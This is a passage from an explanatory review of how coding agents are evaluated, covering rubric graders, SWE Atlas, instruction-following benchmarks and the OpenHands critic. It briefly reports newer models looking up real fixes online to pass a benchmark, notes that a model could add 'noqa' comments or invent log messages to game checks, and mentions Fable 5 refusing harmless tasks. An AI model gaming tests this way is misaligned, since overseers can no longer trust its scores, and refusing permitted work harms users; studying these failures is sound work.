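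Reviewers still have good reason to care about unneeded code. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues checked in the agents' patches, 89% changed what the program did on some inputs. But models may not be good at finding unneeded code. When the researchers asked models to justify each part of their own patches and drop what they couldn't justify, about two-thirds of the dropped code was unneeded, but the models found only 36% of all the unneeded code. A separate grader with a good rubric might do better than a model reviewing its own work, but a rule against unnecessary changes won't produce consistent verdicts if the grader can't recognise them.

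The proposed rule is also stricter than Google's published advice to its engineers. *Small CLs*, part of the company's code review guide, recommends that each change do one self-contained thing, with larger restructuring kept separate from bug fixes. But it allows small cleanups, such as correcting a local variable's name, and lets developers and reviewers judge where the limit is. It also expects tests with any change to the program's logic. The engineers who deleted demands for extra tests may have had a good reason to depart from this, since each sanitizer bug already came with a failing test.

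A criterion closer to that advice might read "the patch contains no restructuring or new behaviour unrelated to the bug". Patch B in the booking example would fail it for renaming variables in three unrelated files. A patch that corrected one misspelled name beside the fix would pass, although both patches would be invalid under the Rule of Minimalism. People would still disagree about borderline cases, but the criterion would be clearer to the grader.

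### Raters who used the grader's rubric

The engineers and the grader worked from the same rubrics, so a bad criterion could produce perfect agreement. Suppose a patch sets a member variable's missing starting value in every constructor. If the rubric requires an in-class initializer, the engineers and the grader will both reject the patch, and kappa will rise even though the fix works.

The shared rubric also gives the revised version an advantage over the draft. If an editor deletes a requirement, the engineers will accept patches that don't meet it, but a grader using the draft will reject them. Those rejections will count as errors whether or not the editor was right to delete the requirement. Some of the rise in kappa from 0.38 to 0.57 would therefore have occurred even if the edits had not improved the rubrics.

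Better agreement among graders doesn't guarantee better agreement with independent experts either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models grade news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite, for clarity, the criteria on which the models disagreed most. On the news summaries, the graders then agreed better with one another, but not detectably better with expert ratings. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the researchers' standard for an improvement. Google's engineers may have made better edits than a model would, but their study has no independent verdicts that could confirm this.

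The paper's authors did all the rating, and the patches came from Google's own repair agent. Le and colleagues recruited outside developers for their study because researchers who judge their own tools' patches may be biased. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their raters hadn't written the code and may have lacked context. Google could recruit outside developers too, or ask the engineers who own the code to judge the patches without seeing the rubric. The pilot suggests that engineers without a shared rubric would often disagree, so several would have to judge each patch and discuss the difficult ones.

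The study also didn't measure how much time the method saves. If there are only three patches for a bug, reading them may take less time than having two engineers revise a rubric. The rubric is more likely to save time when there are 20 patches, or when Google tests each new version of its repair agent on the same bugs. Shi and colleagues plan to measure this in a user study.

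## Expert-written rubrics for refactoring, tests and questions about code

Google's engineers corrected criteria that a model had drafted, whereas software engineers wrote the criteria themselves for SWE Atlas, a benchmark from Scale AI. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE Atlas* that their model grader agreed well with people on whether a piece of work met each criterion (kappa 0.88) and rarely changed its verdict when it graded the same work again. But they tested repeated grading on only one of the benchmark's three kinds of task, and they didn't ask any project's maintainers whether the criteria described work they would accept.

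The benchmark covers work that a single pass-or-fail test measures poorly. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) announced the full set of 284 tasks in May. In 70 of them, an agent refactors code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. In another 90 it writes missing tests, and in the remaining 124 it answers questions about how a program behaves.

### How the engineers wrote and checked the criteria

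The tasks come from 18 open-source projects. Scale's engineers had to get to know each project first, whereas FrontierCode's tasks were written by maintainers of the projects. For each task, they wrote an instruction, a rubric and a reference solution that passes every check. Three other experts then audited the task, and Scale removed any criterion that at least two of them called invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive. The paper doesn't report how many criteria this removed.

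The finished rubrics average 10.5 criteria for questions, 17.1 for tests and 17.4 for refactoring. Each criterion should be atomic (it checks one thing) and self-contained (a grader can check it without outside knowledge). Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* page on refactoring gives an example from SimpleLogin, an email service. The agent has to move the code that deletes a customer's domain out of a controller (code that handles web requests) and into its own function. One maintainability criterion is "Calls delete_custom_domain from the domain detail controller", and one cleanup criterion is "Removes all 4 unused imports from the domain detail controller", both of which a grader can look for in the patch.

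Another criterion in that rubric requires a function with a specific name in a specific file, but the published instruction mentions neither the name nor the file. In 64% of the refactoring tasks, the agent also receives a specification of the names the new code must use. The criterion is fair if the agent received one for this task, and over-specified if it didn't.

The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, answers yes or no to one criterion at a time. For refactoring, its prompt includes the task, the patch and an instruction not to judge the patch's quality independently, so the experts' criteria have to cover everything that should affect the grade.

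Each criterion is either a must-have or a nice-to-have, with no weights. Work that misses a single must-have fails the whole task, much like a patch that fails one of FrontierCode's blockers.

Some criteria describe faults, such as "Modifies existing test files in the repository", and for these a "yes" counts against the patch. The grader's prompt is inconsistent about how to answer them. Its general rule is to answer "yes" when the condition in the criterion is present, but for its example, "Does NOT introduce a new dependency on `unsafe` Rust code", it says "yes" means the patch *did* introduce one. A grader following the general rule would answer "yes" for a patch that adds no such dependency, and the scoring program would count that as a failure. The negative criteria that Scale publishes from actual tasks avoid this problem by naming the fault directly.

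### Refactoring

Refactoring tasks have 18 tests on average. The benchmark runs the project's tests before and after the agent's changes, along with any hidden tests for the new interface, and fails the patch if a relevant test stops passing. It also fails any patch that edits the test files.

These tests can show that the program still works, but often can't show that the agent reorganised it. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in larger jobs, where an agent has to move a whole project to different technology but could pass the tests by copying the original implementation. The benchmark of 20 such migrations therefore includes an audit of whether the migration took place.

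One SWE Atlas task shows what a rubric adds to hidden tests. The agent has to move code for collecting and sending request data in k6, a tool for load-testing websites, into a separate package and make the old code use it. The rubric has 18 must-have criteria. About half require functions and interfaces that the hidden tests also use, so a patch without them would fail the tests anyway. The six that add most require the agent to replace three old calls, lengthen a timeout and delete two old definitions. An agent that built the new package but left the old code in place could pass the new package's tests but would fail these six criteria.

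This rubric also has gaps. It requires the agent to stop calling the old functions that create the collector and the sender, but doesn't require it to delete them. And although the agent is instructed to make minimal changes, the only criterion about unwanted edits concerns test files, so a patch with unrelated edits to other source files could meet all 18 criteria.

Hidden tests and rubric criteria can catch different faults in the same patch. Another k6 task required adding a method that runs a script once and returns the saved result on later calls, and removing the method and fields it replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the method, but it ran the script on every call, which a hidden test caught. The model also left the old code in place, a fault that a cleanup criterion is meant to catch.

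On tests alone, every model Raghavendra and colleagues compared would have passed 60 to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The share of patches that met every must-have criterion was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, and the gap was largest for the weaker models. Part of that gap could come from requiring a patch to meet every must-have criterion, because there are many of them and one unfair criterion is enough to fail it. But a maintainer would recognise the common failures as problems. Scale AI found that agents often moved code to a shared module but didn't connect every part of the program that needed it, or didn't delete the original. They also left unused imports behind. Agents commonly left comments that described the old structure too, but documentation is only nice-to-have and doesn't affect the score.

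Agents did best at relocation, which mostly means moving files and updating references to them. The four leading agents passed 57 to 67% of these tasks. On tasks that required breaking up long or tangled code, the best two agents passed about half.

### Writing tests

An agent that writes tests also submits a list of them, called a manifest, and a model grader checks that the list is accurate. The benchmark then runs the listed tests twice. They should pass on the working code and fail after a mutation, in which the benchmark replaces the tested function's body with a stub, a placeholder that does none of the work.

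Paperless-ngx, a document archive, has a function that processes incoming mail, and the stub for it returns 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test with messages that had already been read, where the function should return 0 and change nothing. The test passed on both the working function and the stub, so it failed the mutation check. The reference tests used cases where the function has to do something, such as marking unread messages as read.

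GPT-5.4's test has some value because it would catch a version that wrongly processed old messages again. Raghavendra and colleagues complain that agents rarely test what a function should *not* do, but the benchmark will penalise an agent for such a test if it only confirms that nothing happens, because that test would also pass on a stub that does nothing. The agent has to combine the test with a check for a visible effect.

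Other stubs are too easy to catch. Some raise an error as soon as the program calls them, so even a test that calls the function and checks nothing meets the benchmark's requirement that tests fail on the stub. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the mutation check is coarse. It shows that a test fails when a function is missing, but real bugs are usually subtler.

The rubric covers what the mutation check can't, mainly whether the agent tested every situation in the instruction. For one k6 task, the engineers wrote 14 criteria, and only the five on coverage are must-have. One of those five requires the test to compare an exact count "using assert.Equal". The instruction called for an exact count and for following existing test patterns, but a grader applying the criterion literally would fail a test that made the same comparison with another function.

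The remaining nine criteria, which don't affect the score, cover where the tests go, how the agent names them, and whether they reuse the project's helper functions. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* page on test writing reports that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently created new test files when it should have added to existing ones. A maintainer might well ask for changes, but the task can still count as resolved.

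Agents failed mainly because their tests didn't cover some situations. Writing more tests didn't help, and agents that wrote many failed the mutation check more often because some of the extra tests were unrelated to the function being tested.

### Answering questions

Answers to questions about code are graded almost entirely by the rubric, and an answer must meet every criterion to pass. The only executed check fails an agent that changed the project's code.

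Many questions ask the agent to run the software and report what happens. In one, a k6 user suspects a bug because some timings are zero, especially on Windows. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* page on questions shows part of the rubric, including the item "States that the Windows issue is not a race condition that needs fixing". An answer that agreed with the user's suspicion would fail.

Other criteria check only whether the answer covers a topic. A rubric about Grafana, a monitoring system, includes "Reports whether evaluation results appear out of order". Read literally, this criterion could be met by an answer that reports that they do or by one that reports that they don't. The engineers added "no reordering observed" as an example, but the grader's instructions for refactoring treat such examples as optional. If the grader also treated this example as optional, it could pass an answer that wrongly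 reports reordering.

The grader also scores the final answer without repeating the agent's experiment. An agent that invented convincing log messages could get credit for evidence it never collected, unless the messages contradicted a criterion.

Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the leading agents' failures. GPT models mostly failed by leaving something out. In the Claude models' answers, 46% of the failed criteria were missed for lack of evidence from a live run, because the agent had explained the code without running it. One question was about email replies that reached the wrong user. GPT-5.4 reproduced the fault and traced it through four replies, but failed because it hadn't tried a reply that matched no user. Whether the question required that test is debatable, but under this rule the answer received no credit.

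### Scores

The table gives the percentage of attempts that met every requirement. The refactoring scores date from June 2026, the question scores from October and the test scores from November. Each agent used its developer's own program, Claude Code or Codex.

| Model | Questions | Tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3 | 49.6 | 46.7 |
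| Claude Fable 5 | 39.0 | 55.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.2 | 62.2 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0 | 67.0 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1 | 50.7 | – |

The best scores for questions and tests have risen by more than 20 points since May. Fable 5 scored low for questions partly because its security filters made it refuse some harmless tasks, and Scale counted each refusal as a failure.

Scale gives margins of error of about 5 to 7 points, which are probably too narrow because Scale calculates them as if three attempts at the same task were independent. An agent that succeeds at a task once is much more likely to succeed at it again. In the original study, GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of all its attempts and passed all three on 29.2% of tasks. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have passed all three on only about 8% of tasks. There are only 70 refactoring tasks,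 so the true margin for refactoring could be as large as 12 points, and the scores don't establish which of these models is best at refactoring.

Scores also depend on the program the model runs in. Opus 4.7 scored 10 points higher on refactoring and almost 5 points lower on test writing in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that only lets the model run shell commands.

Some agents also looked up the answers. In the original study, Raghavendra and colleagues found only four refactoring attempts in which an agent searched for the project's code online, and all four failed. By July, Scale AI had seen newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, look for the real fixes online, in the project's history and in installed packages. Scale AI then changed the test-writing dataset to prevent this. Fable 5's refactoring score dates from before that change, so looked-up solutions may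 have contributed to the score.

### How well the graders agreed

Raghavendra and colleagues checked the grading in three ways.

| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three models against one another | 1,306 verdicts on single criteria | Kappa 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, 0.74 for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Opus 4.5 against itself, five times | 510 criteria, on answers to 30 questions | All five verdicts the same on 99.2% |
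| Three models against people | 200 gradings from all three kinds of task | Kappa 0.88 for Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5, 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro |

In the second check, Opus 4.5's verdicts varied on only about four of the 510 criteria, which shows that it is very consistent on clear criteria about written answers. This isn't evidence that expert authorship makes verdicts steadier, because Scale's earlier study, which used a different grader, found that 2 of 100 machine-written criteria were unstable.

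It may not carry over to code either. To grade an answer, the model looks for a statement in a page or two of text, but a refactoring patch can run to 2,000 changed lines. The k6 rubric also includes the item "Introduces compilation error", which a compiler could check far more reliably. Tests of graders on other long outputs give more reason for caution.

The third check did include code, but the paper reports kappa for each grader, not for each kind of task. The 200 gradings covered three kinds of task, an average of fewer than 70 each, so good agreement on questions could hide poor agreement on refactoring. Even if the gradings are independent, the kappa of 0.88 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. The responses came from GPT-5 and from Opus 4.5 itself, so a grader's bias towards its own work would be a problem, though yes-or-no criteria leave less room for that bias than an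 overall mark.

Under the pass rule, a grader that is right on 19 criteria out of 20 can still get many final results wrong. A kappa of 0.88 corresponds to about 94% raw agreement if half the criteria are met, or 96% if four-fifths are. If every disagreement were an independent mistake by the grader, an answer that truly met ten criteria would get ten correct verdicts only 54 to 66% of the time. The real figure must be higher than 54%, since Opus 5 passes 63% of the questions. The grader's mistakes probably cluster on a few awkward criteria, and some disagreements must be the human's mistakes.

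Changing the grader could also change the scores. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 disagreed on roughly one in twelve to one in eight verdicts. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to compare scores only when they come from the same version of the same grader.

As in Google's study, good agreement on verdicts doesn't show that the criteria belong in the rubric. The refactoring tasks do start from changes that the projects merged, so the criteria describe something maintainers once accepted, but may describe it too closely.

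To check for memorised solutions, Raghavendra and colleagues compared the lines added by Opus 4.6's successful refactoring patches with those added by the reference patches. On average, 51% of the distinct lines added by either patch were in both. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 35%. Much of this overlap is natural because refactoring moves existing code around. The figures show that agents can pass without copying the reference, but they don't show how often a good but different design fails. To find that out, Scale would need to compare the successful patches with those that passed the tests but failed the rubric, and have a maintainer read the ones least like the reference.

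## Checking whether code follows the user's instructions

The criteria in SWE Atlas came from engineers who had studied each project. Users also set requirements, such as a limit on line length or a format for comments, and a program can check many of these without a model grader. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on such instructions alongside ordinary tests of correctness. When each task had five instructions, even the best models followed all five on only about half of the tasks. Models that followed instructions better also tended to get higher ratings from human voters, although the voters were judging other code.

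Researchers from Google DeepMind and two American universities first posted the study as "Vibe Checker" in October 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The original title refers to vibe coding, in which a user has a model write and revise code in conversation until the result feels right.

### How VeriCode turns instructions into checks

The instructions come from VeriCode, a list of 30 that the researchers compiled for the study. They started with rules from Ruff, a Python style checker with more than 800, and added some instructions about explanations outside the code. They dropped rules that overlapped or rarely applied. Then they tested the rest on difficult tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and removed any instruction that the model followed more than 90% of the time without passing fewer tests. The remaining instructions are therefore harder to follow than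 typical style rules, so the scores probably understate how well models follow ordinary ones.

| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding style and conventions | 9 | Keep every line within 79 characters |
| Logic and code patterns | 9 | Give each function at most two branches, such as loops and `if` statements |
| Documentation and commenting | 6 | Describe each function in Google's docstring format |
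| Error handling | 4 | Use the standard error type `OSError` instead of its older names |
| Libraries | 2 | Handle files with `pathlib` instead of older functions |

Many instructions have adjustable settings. For example, the line limit could be 88 characters instead of 79. Each instruction comes with a short program that returns pass or fail. For 27 of the 30, the program runs Ruff with the relevant rule switched on. The other three analyse the structure of the code or search for patterns in the text.

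### One task with five instructions

Suppose a user gives all five instructions in the table when asking for a function that reads a file of bookings and adds up the nights for each customer. The model's function has short lines, a Google-style docstring, the right error type and `pathlib`. But it has a loop over the bookings, an `if` that skips cancelled ones and a `try` block in case the file is missing. That makes three branches, one more than the user allowed.

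Zhong and colleagues report two scores for adherence:

$$\mathrm{IF}_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} I_j \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IF}_{\text{task}} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} I_j$$

Here $k$ is the number of instructions, and $I_j$ is 1 if the code follows instruction $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The booking function follows four of the five, so its instruction-level score is 0.8. Its task-level score is 0 because that score requires following all five. Correctness is a separate measurement, so this function could still pass every test.

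Two models with the same instruction-level score can have very different task-level scores. For example, if each model attempts five tasks with five instructions per task and breaks five of the 25 instructions, both score 80% at the instruction level. A model that breaks all five instructions in one task also scores 80% at the task level, while a model that breaks one instruction in every task scores 0%.

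The study took 1,140 practical programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and 1,055 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. For each task, Claude Opus 4 went through the 30 instructions in random order and picked five that were relevant and didn't conflict. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of these choices and found no problems.

The models are tested in two settings. In single-turn generation, the prompt contains the task and all the instructions, and the model answers once. In multi-turn editing, the model first writes code for the task alone, then receives the instructions one at a time and revises the code after each. The whole conversation stays in its context, and only the last version is graded.

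### What happens as instructions accumulate

None of the instructions changes what the code should do, yet adding them usually made the code less likely to work. With five instructions in one prompt, the share of tasks that passed their tests fell by an average of just under 6% for practical tasks and 6.6% for contest problems, relative to the same model's result without instructions. The contest average covers only 24 models because the other seven too often failed to return a complete answer. o4-mini's pass rate on practical tasks fell from 52.3% to about 47.3%, a relative loss of 9.6%. Claude Opus 4 did slightly better on practical tasks with five instructions than with none, according to the paper's detailed results, although the introduction says that every model lost correctness.

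The tests themselves may cause some of the loss. For example, a test that replaces Python's built-in `open` function with a fake can fail a program that has correctly switched to `pathlib`. But only about 2% of the instructions on practical tasks concern libraries, so this probably explains little of the loss.

Correctness fell further in multi-turn editing, where each revision could break something, with average losses of about 9% on practical tasks and 10% on contest problems. But the models followed more instructions. Their task-level scores were 3 to 4.5 points higher than in the single-turn setting on practical tasks, and about 8 points higher on contest problems.

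Task-level adherence fell steeply as instructions were added. The table shows this for Claude Opus 4's single-turn results on practical tasks. The last column gives the task-level score we would expect if the model's failures on different instructions were independent, calculated as the instruction-level score raised to the power of the number of instructions.

| Instructions | Instructions followed | Tasks with all followed | Expected if independent |
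|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 87% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 86% | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 86% | 53% | 54% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4 followed each instruction almost as reliably with five as with one. Its task-level score fell mainly because more instructions gave it more chances to miss one. The paper accurately describes task-level success as collapsing, but this doesn't mean the model starts to ignore instructions when a user gives it five. The 47% score was the best single-turn result on practical tasks. In multi-turn editing, GPT-5 reached 49% on practical tasks and 50% on contest problems.

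Documentation was the main weakness. Among seven leading models on the practical tasks, adherence ranged from 52% to 81% for documentation but was at least 96% for error handling. The error-handling figure may overstate adherence, because a check for outdated error names passes any code that doesn't use one, including code that handles no errors.

The order of the instructions had a smaller effect. When a single prompt contained five instructions, the 31 models on average followed the first on 76% of practical tasks, the third on 72% and the last on 74%. In multi-turn editing, they followed the last instruction most often, at 79%, compared with 75% for the first and 73% for the second. On contest problems, the drop for middle instructions was less clear, but models still followed the first instruction most often in a single prompt and the last most often in multi-turn editing.

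Later edits sometimes undid earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the first instruction on 80% of practical tasks immediately after receiving it, but after four more rounds only 61% of its programs still complied. GPT-5 showed no such decline, starting at 85% and ending at 86%. For models that do lose compliance, it would make sense to rerun every check after each edit.

### Adherence and human votes

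To find out whether adherence matters to users, Zhong and colleagues compared their scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Its coding section had collected more than 800,000 votes, which the site converts into a rating for each model. The researchers used the ratings from 18 September 2025 and combined their two scores as follows:

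$$\text{combined score} = \alpha \times \text{adherence} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{correctness}$$

Correctness is the share of the original tasks that passed their tests, and adherence is the share of tasks on which the model followed a single added instruction. The researchers tried every weight from 0 to 1 to find the one that best matched the ratings.

On the practical tasks, the mix of correctness and adherence that had the highest Pearson correlation with the ratings gave adherence a weight of 0.4. The published scores of the 30 rated models give a correlation of about 0.66 for correctness alone, 0.70 for adherence alone and 0.75 for this mix. When the researchers compared only the order of the models, the best weight on adherence was 0.7. The best mixes were similar for contest problems, but correctness alone matched the ratings better than adherence alone on those problems.

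Even with a weight of 0.4, adherence contributed more than correctness to the differences in the combined score, because adherence scores varied about twice as much between models. The weight therefore doesn't mean that adherence accounts for 40% of what users want. The researchers also chose the weight that best fitted these particular models. Since the options included 0 and 1, the best mix could not have done worse than either score alone.

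More importantly, a stronger model tends to pass more tests, follow more instructions and win more votes, so instruction following could correlate with the ratings even if voters ignored it. Averaging two imperfect measures of general ability often gives a better one, which could explain why the mix did best.

The comparison is reasonable evidence that an adherence score helps predict which models people will prefer, but it can't show which of two functions a developer would choose. The voters wrote their own prompts and never saw the code that VeriCode checked. Claude Opus 4 might win their votes because it explains its code well, and they might not care whether its lines stay within 79 characters. To test whether adherence affects which code developers prefer, a study would need to have them choose between pairs of code samples whose adherence is known.

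### What a program can check

A program gives the same verdict every time it checks the same code, while model graders are not fully consistent. Programs can also be more accurate. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, used both programs and a model grader to check 120 runs against the same checklist. The programs agreed with human annotators on 97.3% of the items and the model on 92.2%. On whole tasks, the programs matched the human verdict 113 times and the model 95 times. The programs could read the exact state of the software, while the model had to infer it from partial evidence.

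A checking program with a fault repeats it every time. VeriCode's published code keeps Ruff's default exceptions, including one that skips any line with a `noqa` comment. A model could add that comment to a long line and pass the line-length check without shortening the line.

Other instructions have no exact check. For "Keep this readable", a program can measure line length and count branches, but code can stay within limits on both and still have meaningless variable names. "Do only what I asked" is even harder to check, because a program can list the files that a patch changes, but someone has to understand the request to decide whether each change serves it. A style checker would not flag Patch B's unrelated renaming in the booking example if the new names followed the rules. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their checks also don't cover maintainability and interface design, and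 suggest adding a model grader for such requirements.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,759 rules for contributors from the documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 989 concerned something that a program could inspect in the code or in the record of the run. The researchers also excluded recommendations and rules outside an agent's control, which left 823, or 47% of the original rules. Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check each one. Two experienced engineers reviewed 150 of these programs and accepted 87%, so roughly one in eight may check its rule incorrectly.

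One Django rule requires `assertIs(x, True)` when a test expects a true value. An agent's patch passed all the tests but used `assertTrue`, a violation that a program can find immediately. Across four models, agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 93.4% of the tasks in one setup but complied with only 61.3% of the applicable rules. About half of all violations happened during the run, for example in how the agent ran the tests, and wouldn't be visible in the patch.

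Agents broke the rules partly because they often didn't read them. They had links to the documentation and an instruction to consult it, but searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. Compliance rose by about nine points when the researchers put all the rules in one local file.

Many projects now write their own instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of these files with 6,541 real changes that agents made while the files were in force. A small model wrote the checking scripts, which covered most of the instructions that should leave visible evidence in the code. Agents followed most of the instructions that had a script, but there was a sharp split between those they followed consistently and those they never followed. Some of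 that split may come from faulty scripts, since a script that checks for the wrong thing could fail every change and make it look as if agents always ignored the instruction. A script could qualify by passing two of ten tests if another script largely agreed with it.

### Long conversations and model graders

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents follow instructions over a long session, using both programs and model graders. Each of its 100 tasks has a project instruction file and a conversation of about seven turns, in which the user asks for a basic program and then for extensions to it. The file sets rules for the whole session, and each turn can add or replace up to two rules. A model wrote the conversations and checklists, and 17 students reviewed them.

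Some rules are easy to check, such as indenting with four spaces, while others need judgement, such as not adding error handling for situations that can't occur. The researchers decided by hand how to check each rule. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote scripts to check the objective ones. For the rest, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro inspected the project and the record of the run, then decided whether the coding agent had complied.

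An average turn has 13 checks, because earlier rules stay in force. An agent that keeps breaking the same rule loses credit at every turn. The table gives results for four of the 11 models, all running in Claude Code.

| Model | Rules followed, turns 1–2 | Rules followed, turns 9–10 | Rules followed, average | Turns with every rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 80.4% | 12.7% |
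| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 71.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 50.5% | 60.6% | 1.1% |

Most models had no perfect turns after the sixth. This is partly because rules accumulate, as in the single-turn results for Claude Opus 4, but here the share of rules followed also fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more than 23 points between the first turns and the last. Rules in the instruction file held up better than those in the conversation, so the file is probably the better place for a lasting requirement. Agents also had more trouble when the user replaced a rule than when the user added one.

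Several of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.2, the top-ranked model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also graded its own runs, though it ranked well below the leaders.

To check the grading, people assessed 400 of the checklist items. They agreed with the scripts on 92.1% of the items scripts had checked and with the model grader on 92.4% of the others. The model grader had the harder items, so these similar rates don't show that the two methods are equally accurate. The scripts' error rate of about 8% is high for objective rules, and suggests that a model can misread a rule when writing a script, much as it can when grading directly.

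As with SWE Atlas, small grading errors add up when a score requires meeting every rule, so some of the turns that Wen and colleagues count as imperfect probably met them all.

The choice of grader also affects such scores. In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three models grade the same agent runs on 217 tasks, with about 33 checklist items each. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of items met varied only from 85% to 87% between graders, but the share of runs that met every item varied from 25.9% to 31.3%. For Doubao-Seed-1.8, the share of runs that met every item varied from 8.0% to 12.1%, so changing the grader could raise that score by half.

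Model graders have done worse in other tests of instruction following. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, they agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. *PROBE* (2026), a study of agents that use tools in other kinds of work, found that a model grader agreed with people about rule violations at close to chance level. The human annotators disagreed with each other on only one of more than 200 cases, so unclear rules can't explain the grader's errors.

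## A 24-item rubric for whole agent runs

A critic from OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent of the same name, also reads long logs. The critic is a small model that uses the record of an agent's run to predict whether the agent's work will last. To train it, Wang and colleagues had a larger model label about 150,000 pieces of work with a rubric of 24 features. Learning these features helped the critic choose between runs on SWE-bench Verified. The evidence from real use is weaker, and the study reports no human check of the labels.

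### From conversations to segments

A benchmark run has one request and one test result. In real use, someone asks for a change, looks at the result and asks for something else, and several conversations may contribute to one pull request. A single verdict would be hard to trace to any particular piece of work.

Wang and colleagues therefore cut each conversation into segments, each starting with a user message and ending when the agent signals that it has finished. In the booking example, "fix the export" and everything the agent does in response would be one segment. If the user then writes "reuse the existing function", that starts another. The researchers collected 38,241 conversations with OpenHands' agent and divided them into 151,837 segments.

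### The 24 features

The same 24 features apply to every segment. Nearly all of them describe possible faults or complaints, and all but one are yes-or-no questions.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Agent behaviour (13) | Misunderstood the user's goal; ignored explicit instructions; didn't inspect relevant code or documents; didn't ask about an ambiguous request; misused tools or set them up wrongly; repeated the same failed action at least three times; skipped reasonable tests; didn't investigate failures; delivered incomplete or broken code; put files in the wrong place or created unnecessary ones; added features nobody requested (scope creep); took risky actions without permission; other |
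| User follow-up (9) | Overall sentiment (positive, neutral or negative); clarifies the request; corrects a mistake; changes direction; asks the agent to commit, push or merge; complains about slowness or excessive scope; expresses frustration; asks the agent to undo or remove work; other |
| Infrastructure (2) | An outside failure, such as a provider's outage; a failure the agent caused earlier, such as a server it left running |

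To devise the list, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 a random sample of real conversations and benchmark runs and asked which behaviours separated the successes from the failures. Experts then merged overlapping features, split broad ones and tightened the definitions until the list stopped changing.

o3 then labelled every segment. Its instructions are to mark a feature as present only with specific evidence, preferably a short quotation, and to answer "no" when in doubt. It reads the segment and the user's next message, if there is one, but not whether the project merged the work or how much of the code survived.

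The next message can still reveal part of the outcome. If a user writes "undo that migration", o3 marks a request to undo work, and the code will probably disappear soon afterwards, so the link between that feature and lost code is close to automatic.

### Whether the labels are right

The experts reviewed the definitions, not o3's answers. An appendix tests how well the critic reproduces o3's labels, which, according to its caption, isn't "human-verified correctness". The mean AUROC was 0.78 over the 15 features about the agent and the infrastructure. AUROC was highest for repeated failed actions (0.94) and only 0.70 for both scope creep and ignored instructions. If o3 systematically misjudges scope creep, a critic that perfectly reproduces its labels will make the same mistakes.

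In that test, o3 flagged ignored instructions in 40% of segments and scope creep in 22%. (The printed counts work out to about 3,550 segments, not the stated 1,547, so the test may include benchmark runs.) Agents may break instructions that often, but o3 could also be too strict.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study with a human check, gives some idea of the risk. It used GPT-5.4 to look for misunderstandings and other breakdowns in 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, and counted a breakdown only if the developer had objected to something. GPT-5.4 initially found 29,896 breakdowns but kept only 54% of them after reviewing them against the evidence. One common reason for a false alarm was that the agent had departed from GPT-5.4's standard for good behaviour, although the developer hadn't complained. OpenHands' procedure doesn't include a second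 review of the findings.

Two experts then read 200 of the remaining findings and judged 93% to be genuine. They also sorted 100 of them by type, cause and severity, among other attributes. GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answers 82% of the time on average, while the two experts had agreed with each other 78% of the time before they conferred. It did better on the type of breakdown (84%) than on its cause (72%) or the severity of the damage (64%). So a model can label such findings fairly well after careful filtering, at least when the developer's own words show that something went wrong. o3 often lacked that evidence, since many segments have no reply.

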